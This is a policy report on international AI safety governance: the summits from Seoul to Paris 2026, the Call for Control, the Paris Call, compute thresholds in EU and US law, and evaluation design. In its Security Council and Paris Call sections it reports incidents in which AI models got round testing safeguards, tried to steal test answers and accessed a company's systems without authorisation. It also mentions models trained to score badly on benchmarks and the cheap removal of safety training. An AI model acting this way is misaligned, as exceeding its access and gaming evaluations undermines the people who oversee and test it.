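France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and chaired it jointly with India. Safety became one of several subjects, alongside investment, jobs, energy use and access to the technology. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that the signatories of the closing statement called for closer coordination of AI governance through a "global dialogue", and for measures against "market concentration". They did not mention thresholds or present the proposals that ministers had promised in Seoul.

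Press reports differed on how many countries signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported 58, including China, France and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. Agence Europe reported about a hundred. The higher figure probably reflects attendance, because the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) opens by mentioning participants from more than 100 countries.

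The United States and the UK refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. A firmer text might have persuaded the British to sign, but it would have been even less acceptable to the Americans.

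China signed the statement in Paris but not the ministers' statement in Seoul, and the United States did the reverse, so neither summit produced a text on AI risk that both governments signed.

### New Delhi, February 2026: more signatures and no limits

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. By its end, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the UK, had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Its themes include access to computing resources, economic growth, skills, science, energy efficiency and trustworthy AI. The signatories described their cooperation as voluntary and set no limits on models.

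This was the first summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China signed, but that did not mean the two governments had moved closer on limits. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

A group of foreign and Indian developers also made separate commitments on frontier AI, promising to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve model testing in more languages and cultural settings. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could reveal failures that English tests miss, including safeguards that stop working when the user changes language. But the companies made no new promise about when to withhold a model, and the New Delhi commitments do not replace the ones from Seoul.

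### The United Nations dialogue and the Call for Control

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created along with its scientific panel, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, write in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that it brought together 170 countries, companies and civil society. Governments did not sign a declaration, but the co-chairs wrote a non-binding summary.

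The two authors had led the dialogue's work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In September, they recommended that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. This was their own recommendation, not a decision of the 170 countries.

On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland and a group of other governments published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

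In their third request, the leaders asked UN members only to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This goes further than the Seoul statement in one respect, since it describes what governments would do once a model crossed a threshold, which is to meet. But the leaders did not say which capabilities they had in mind, who would choose the thresholds or who would report a crossing, and a meeting would not oblige anyone to stop.

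The list of 21 September contains the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the number of countries had reached 21 a day later. The United States and China, which have the most direct authority over the leading American and Chinese developers, had not signed, and neither had the UK, France, Japan or India.

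France, whose absence Le Monde Informatique put in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, was still interested in the issue. It held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and called a meeting on AI for 23 September. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the July breach at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models had been trying to steal the answers to a test. Several versions of Anthropic's model Claude had also entered a company's systems without authorisation, although they were not supposed to have internet access. Barrot summoned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to the Council, and described the meeting as the start of a slow but irreversible effort at international regulation.

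### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

Seven weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Governments and companies jointly signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three main commitments.

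The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with shared technical standards and testing methods. They will focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from increasingly autonomous or misaligned models. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test results.

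Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will set up ways to shut a model down, including during training and when only their own staff are using it. Governments recognised the need to clarify who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, especially across borders.

The signatories want faster alerts about serious incidents and a common way to classify them. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation.

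The commitment to shut models down is the most concrete, and it covers models still being tested, which summit texts often neglect. A rule covering only public releases would have missed the models that broke into Hugging Face, because they were undergoing tests. However, developers promised to shut down only operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged the problem of abliteration, in which someone alters such a model to remove its refusals, but they did not agree on a remedy.

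Elsewhere the wording gives developers considerable discretion. They will support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already gives evaluators limited access could argue that it need not give them more. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised. These standards may differ between countries, and where a country has none, there is nothing to comply with.

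The Paris Call sets no shared risk thresholds, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the declaration is too weak. CeSIA had helped lead a 2025 campaign for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, so it was judging the declaration against a goal due in less than two months.

The objection is accurate about the text. Developers promised to have a means of shutting a model down, but not to use it at any particular point. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to stop when they could no longer keep a risk below their own thresholds. On the other hand, governments can hardly agree on limits while nobody can compare their test results. Standard formats and shared incident reports would help if the signatories produce them, but the declaration gives no date for either.

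#### Who signed the Paris Call?

The published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six countries, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and notes that the declaration remains open to new signatures. Stanciuc's report of the following evening also gives six countries. But the Dutch ministry's list, which it posted on 10 November, has nine:

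- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK.

The Dutch list, the fullest official list of governments, explains why reports of the event often leave out Britain and Japan. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), a press release the UK Prime Minister's Office issued on the day of the event, describes the prime minister's part in the meeting but doesn't mention a signature.

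The Dutch ministry names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or the Dutch ministry left it out by mistake. Only the Canadian list includes the civil-society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

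The wording also varies slightly between versions. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version omits verification, which matters because the declaration is about checking what companies do.

Not everyone at the meeting signed, although Macron wrote that everyone there had made commitments. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list.

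### The texts compared

| Text | Date | Signatories | United States and China | Words on thresholds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US only | None | Not binding |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies from both | Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk | Voluntary |
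| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US only | Governments to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Not binding |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China only | None | Not binding |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Both | None | Voluntary |
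| New Delhi frontier commitments | February 2026 | Foreign and Indian developers | US companies | None | Voluntary |
| UN Global Dialogue, co-chairs' summary | July 2026 | None (170 countries took part) | Not open for signature | No agreed threshold | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 countries a day later | Neither | A possible institution would convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Not binding |
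| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list of 10 November | US companies, but neither government | None | Not binding |

The two government texts that mention thresholds have the backing of between 20 and 27 countries, while the two with the most signatures, from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi, do not mention thresholds. Texts that avoid limits attract signatures more easily. But a small group of signatories does not guarantee a firmer text, as the Paris Call shows.

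### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

The companies' deadline fell in February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. In March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. Two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, had joined the original sixteen signatories after Seoul.

| Position when the Paris summit opened | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
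| Published one between the two summits | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft | xAI |
| Had not published one | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the sixteen therefore met the deadline, or ten if xAI's draft counts, which it probably should not. The draft covered only unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The company missed that date too and published the final framework in August 2025.

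The six companies without a framework included the only Chinese company that signed in May 2024 and the leading developer in France, whose president was hosting the summit. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, and none was imposed.

These figures cover only whether a framework existed. Companies had also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, which is harder to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, TIME reported. Google said it was honouring them, and no official body had the task of deciding who was right.

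In his article on the Security Council, Barrot complained more broadly that the incidents of summer 2026 happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had undertaken to make their models more secure. A company can follow its framework faithfully and still fail to foresee what a model will do, so an incident doesn't prove that the company broke a promise. But it does show that publishing a framework on time is a modest achievement.

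### What summits do well and badly

Companies seem to take summit deadlines seriously. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit or as it opened, and xAI published a draft at the same time. They had had nine months to prepare, so the shared timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The deadline had the most effect on companies that had been slower to act, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed.

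A pledge can also prepare the way for a law. In September 2025, California required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Many of them had already written one, so legislators could require something that companies had shown to be feasible.

Through the summits, companies have sometimes made promises that their governments would not, as the three Chinese developers did after Seoul. Summits also attract publicity, which makes it awkward for executives to stay away or say nothing about risk. The heads of leading AI companies have now answered questions before the Security Council as well as at summits.

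Summits have been much worse at carrying work from one host to the next. The series has no permanent secretariat, and each host chooses the name and the agenda. Ministers in Seoul gave themselves until the Paris summit to develop proposals on thresholds, but France had other priorities, and nobody else was responsible for reminding the ministers. The companies' Seoul commitments fared better than the governments' because each company could write a framework by itself, while common thresholds required governments to keep working together between summits.

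The Paris Call credits several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork for cooperation, including the Seoul company commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control, but does not mention Bletchley, New Delhi or France's own 2025 summit. Its signatories also promised a shared public repository of testing material, although the New Delhi Declaration had already endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, a similar collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

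Only nine of the countries that promised in the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement to identify thresholds had also signed the Call for Control, which returned to the subject, by 21 September 2026: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Those that had not signed the Call included the United States, the UK, France, Japan, India and South Korea.

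Changing hosts does help bring in new countries. India drew in many that have no frontier developers and had not been at Bletchley. These countries live with the effects of models built elsewhere, and would have little say in a process run by a few rich governments. But a new host can bring in new countries without dropping its predecessors' unfinished work. Requiring each host to report on an agreed list of outstanding promises would be enough to keep that work from being dropped.

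Finlay and Bogantes Zamora identify a similar gap at the UN. The scientists who study AI risk and the diplomats who negotiate about it work separately, with no structured way to talk to one another. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel from the scientific panel into the dialogue before it meets again. They also propose a common safety baseline built from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments, and a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part. The baseline would partly solve the continuity problem, because a new host would start from an agreed text.

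### What is planned for 2027

Three meetings or sets of negotiations could take up the question of thresholds in 2027.

The UN Global Dialogue holds its second session in May, and Switzerland hosts the fifth summit in the Bletchley series on 21 and 22 June. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo reported. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Macron in April 2026 that she aimed to hold an AI summit in Japan.

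The most ambitious plan belongs to the UK, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies from the United States. In the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
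2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham spoke of drawing a line in the sand, the principle that humans must always remain in control of AI, but this is too vague to serve as a threshold. He worried most that AI systems might soon build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. To set a threshold for this, governments would have to decide how much human involvement is enough and how to measure it inside a company.

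Some of that detail may come when the AI Security Institute publishes its proposals for new international standards, due before the G20 meets in Miami, where the UK takes over the presidency. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts might work inside the companies. He presented the four principles as the start of a conversation and said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom.

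The G20 includes the United States, China, India, France and Japan, all of which were missing from the Call for Control in September. Their membership makes the G20 a better place than Paris to seek a common limit, but it also makes agreement harder. G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, so any member that objects to a threshold can keep it out of the text.

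## Which models count as frontier models?

Before governments can agree on a limit for frontier models, they have to agree on which models it would cover. The Bletchley definition uses the most advanced models of the day as its standard. This is adequate as a description but hard to turn into a rule, because the standard changes whenever a developer releases a better model.

GPT-4 was one of the most advanced models in November 2023, when a roundtable at Bletchley judged that it made some attacks slightly easier. Newer models are now far more advanced, so it no longer fits the definition of a frontier model. But it is no safer than it was, because anyone who could misuse it in 2023 could misuse the same model in the same way today.

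How much this matters depends on what officials want the category for, and the Bletchley signatories wanted it for two purposes. One was early warning of new abilities. For that, officials should examine whichever models are most advanced, so a category that changes as models advance suits them. The signatories also wanted to control particular dangers, such as expert help with a pathogen, which requires covering every model that can provide it, however old or small.

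The spread of open-weight models makes the second purpose more pressing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI models, put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. Hacking ability that only a few companies can offer in January may therefore be available for anyone to download by August. Models with that ability would by then no longer count as frontier under the Bletchley definition, although more people could use them and nobody could withdraw them. The delay may be longer or shorter in biology.

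### How to count the compute

Most legislators who regulate advanced models have turned to a number that does not move by itself, the amount of compute used in training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give four reasons for using it:

- models trained with more compute tend to be more capable;
- a developer can estimate the amount before training starts;
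- outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing power, can check it without seeing trade secrets;
- large amounts are expensive, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

Compute is less closely linked to capability than the first reason suggests. It is a weaker guide to a model's average score over many tasks than to how well the model predicts the next word, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Helping to design a pathogen is a single task, so high compute is a reason to test a model for that ability but cannot show that the model has it.

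The usual rule of thumb for a large language model is:

**training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter, which makes six in all.

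Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula applies to that fraction. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 600 billion in the formula would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

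A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of training. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. According to Erben and colleagues, the results of the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when everyone is honest. The difference matters mainly for models close to a threshold.

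### What the laws cover

The European Union uses two compute thresholds, but only the higher one is in its AI Act. The lower one comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They allow exceptions, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

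The Act itself sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, which is almost the Bletchley definition. The Commission says in its guidelines that it expects this level of capability to change over time.

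European legislators therefore kept the category of most advanced models, which changes over time, and used a fixed compute threshold as the first test for it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep managing.

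Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

Two US states have chosen a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53 applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its fullest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. On 27 March 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an amended RAISE Act that closely follows the Californian law (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

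For a model to count as a frontier model, New York's legislators originally required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A company counted as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

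| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Models covered | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can designate models below the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
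| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Duty to publish safety protocols above $500 million in annual revenue |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Safety duties from 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure set by decree | Applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market |
| US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Reporting above 10²⁶ operations | Lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
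| China, interim measures on generative AI of 2023 | In force | Generative AI services offered to the public, whatever their compute | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway or mobilise the public |

Chinese officials assess an AI service by who will use it and how it could influence public opinion. A small chatbot with a large audience can therefore face more scrutiny than a much more capable model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. This approach makes sense for controlling what the public reads, but it does little to identify the models that could cause the catastrophic harms discussed at Bletchley.

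Whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP changes how some existing models are classified. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The Commission presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, and providers of open-source models in that class lose their usual exemptions. California does not count it as a frontier model because the state's threshold is 10²⁶.

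The Bletchley signatories also included narrow systems with comparable potential for harm, but these are even harder for the laws to cover. A model that only designs proteins is not general-purpose, so the European rules on systemic risk do not apply to it. Epoch AI also searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. The American order set a separate, much lower threshold to cover biological models, but President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office.

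### How many models are above each threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Of the 25 models among the 33 for which it had numerical estimates, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The European threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered many times more known models than the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ would have.

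The number of models above each threshold is no longer small. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 gave 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

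Most of the additional models will be well behind the leaders. If developers keep increasing the compute of the largest training runs four- to fivefold each year, as they did from 2018 to 2024, a record-setting run will use about a twentieth of the compute of the record run two years later. In 2025, Erben and colleagues already thought that 10²⁵ FLOP would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026.

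There is also an argument for lowering the threshold, because developers can reach a given ability with less compute as they find more efficient ways to train. If the compute required halved every year, an ability that once took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 0.9 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a new model could have it without reaching even the European threshold. Regulators cannot use a single threshold to track both that ability and the leading models for long, since they would have to lower it for the first and raise it for the second.

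### Where compute misleads

Like more efficient training, distillation can make a model more capable than one would expect from its compute. A developer uses the output of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. In the worked example above, the model with 30 billion parameters might be trained on the output of the one with 400 billion. Its own training would still take only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold for advanced models in the table except the rescinded one for biology.

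Regulators could add the larger model's compute to the total, but the accounting quickly becomes arbitrary. A developer might have the large model write ten answers, or a hundred, and keep only the best. Erben and colleagues mention a public training dataset generated by 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute only the companies know. They lean towards treating the production of such data as separate from training.

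New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, JD Supra reported. California's law does not explicitly mention distilled models, and New York has since adopted California's definition.

Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from improving models after their initial training and from letting them use more compute while answering, for instance to produce intermediate steps before a final answer. The gains have been especially large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Extra training adds to the training compute total that regulators look at, but compute spent on answering does not, unless it happens as part of training. A company can therefore make a model considerably more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without changing that total.

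Erben and colleagues consider the compute a model uses to answer queries outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because users decide how much to use. This is a reasonable division of responsibility, but it means that two customers can get quite different capabilities from the same model, depending on what they can pay.

Modification by another company raises a further problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission wanted to spare the many businesses that make small adjustments, and the rule works well for them.

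Some of the most dangerous changes to a model are small. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of compute. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million, so modifying the larger model enough to become its provider would cost more than $8 million. A rule based on compute will miss a cheap change that removes a model's refusals.

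#### Undisclosed training

Applying any of these thresholds requires knowing how much compute a developer used, but many companies no longer publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate it. Epoch AI has no numerical estimate for eight of the 33 models on its list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included them because of their performance and the hardware their developers owned.

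Outsiders can try to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute usually score higher. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

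Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for the compute its developer reports. This may catch some developers who underreport their compute, but a developer with a better training method would look the same. A regulator would need hardware records to tell them apart.

Cloud companies record how much computing time their customers use, because they bill for it. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need other governments' help to obtain these records. A determined developer could also split its training between several cloud companies. Where the developer and the cloud company are part of the same business, the cloud company's records add little assurance. Protection for whistleblowers may be more useful in these cases, since employees know what their company has trained.

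Some models are also outside the rules because their developers do not sell them. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market only if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. The models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still being tested. The Commission expects providers to report planned models before training is complete, but a developer that never intends to release a model in Europe does not have to report it.

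### Other ways to draw the line

One option is to keep compute as the measure but let the threshold move. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out (Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*). Erben and colleagues would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest regulators could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

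With Grok-3 as the largest run, that threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list reach it, which is a manageable number for a regulator. But the list would have the same weakness as the Bletchley definition. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would drop out, although people can still download the Llama model. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because a competitor's training run could change which rules apply to them.

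Regulators could measure capability directly by setting a minimum score on a group of benchmarks. This would cover an efficient small model and exempt an inefficient large one. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and the scores depend on how the testers phrase the questions. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could also train its model to score badly. Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces the effect of manipulating any single result, though a model with a modest overall score could still be very good at one dangerous task.

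Spending is easier to understand than FLOP but harder to measure. Officials would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. They would also have to keep adjusting the threshold, because the same money buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year.

California and New York use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the most extensive duties. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and it helps in deciding what the company can reasonably do, because a large company can afford a safety team. It is less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because it doesn't measure what the model can do. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still not have to publish safety protocols.

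Models can also be classified by their number of users. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use it. This is a sensible test for harms that grow with the number of users, such as a fault that affects thousands of companies at once, but a poor one for biological weapons, where one user may be enough. The count could also be too low for open-weight models, which are the hardest to control, because people who download them may not register.

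Finally, a regulator can decide case by case. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission considers benchmarks, autonomy, access to tools and reach, among other things. In its guidance on AI agents, it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider that disagrees with the designation can ask for a new assessment after six months.

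Designation can deal with distilled models, efficient training and most of the other problems described above, but it is slow and depends on judgement, and a company cannot know in advance whether it will be designated next. Governments applying the same criteria may also well arrive at different lists of models, especially if one of them is home to the developer, whereas a shared numerical threshold can give them the same list.

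### Compute as a first filter

The European system already combines several of these options. The best argument for keeping compute among them is that developers can estimate it before training, while benchmark scores and user numbers arrive too late to help evaluators prepare. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify regulators when they commit the computing power, typically three to four weeks before training begins. Training then takes another two to six months. Evaluators could use that time to prepare their tests and arrange access.

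Compute is much less suitable for the final decision. Some critics, such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker, regard both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as arbitrary, and nothing special happens to a model at either point. This objection is serious if crossing the threshold leads to a ban, but weaker if it only means that somebody examines the model. An airport can reasonably screen every bag above a certain size, provided that it doesn't treat all large bags as bombs or ignore signs of danger in a small one.

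Toh and Jain say that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". In their proposal, regulators rate a model on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating determines how strictly they control access. Compute can therefore move a model into a stricter class but not a looser one. For instance, a distilled model that operates for long periods without supervision could receive the strictest treatment despite its low compute.

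This approach would also make an international agreement easier to start. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is already above the thresholds in the European Union, California and South Korea, and will be above New York's from January. Governments could start by sharing notifications about those models without settling whether 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is the better threshold. China would have to adopt a test it does not currently use, but could do so without changing its rules on public services.

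Models below the threshold would still be harder to designate, because a regulator needs evidence of what a model can do, and its developer may have had no duty to report it. The evidence would then have to come from independent testers, scientific advisers or incident reports. There will be more of this work as capable models become smaller and cheaper.

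## Can governments measure dangerous capabilities in the same way?

Training compute can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but someone still has to test what those models can do. Government institutes can get closely matching scores for the same model if they share their code, settings and scoring rules. When three institutes first tried this in 2024, some of their scores differed by several percentage points until they compared their work in detail. Deciding how much danger a score represents is harder, even when institutes agree on test methods.

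### What an evaluation consists of

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into a company's network. Its evaluators have to choose:

1. a threat scenario, which sets out who the attackers are, what they already know and what they want;
2. tasks that stand in for the scenario, such as finding a password on a deliberately vulnerable computer;
3. the tools the model may use, such as a command line or a web browser;
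4. how many attempts the model gets, and how long each may last;
5. a rule for scoring the results, and a person or program to apply it;
6. a way of getting from the score to a conclusion about danger.

Two competent teams can make different choices at every step. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One team could correctly report a success rate of 10% and another 65%. The 10% figure matters more if the defenders would catch an attacker after one mistake, and the 65% figure matters more if the attacker can keep trying.

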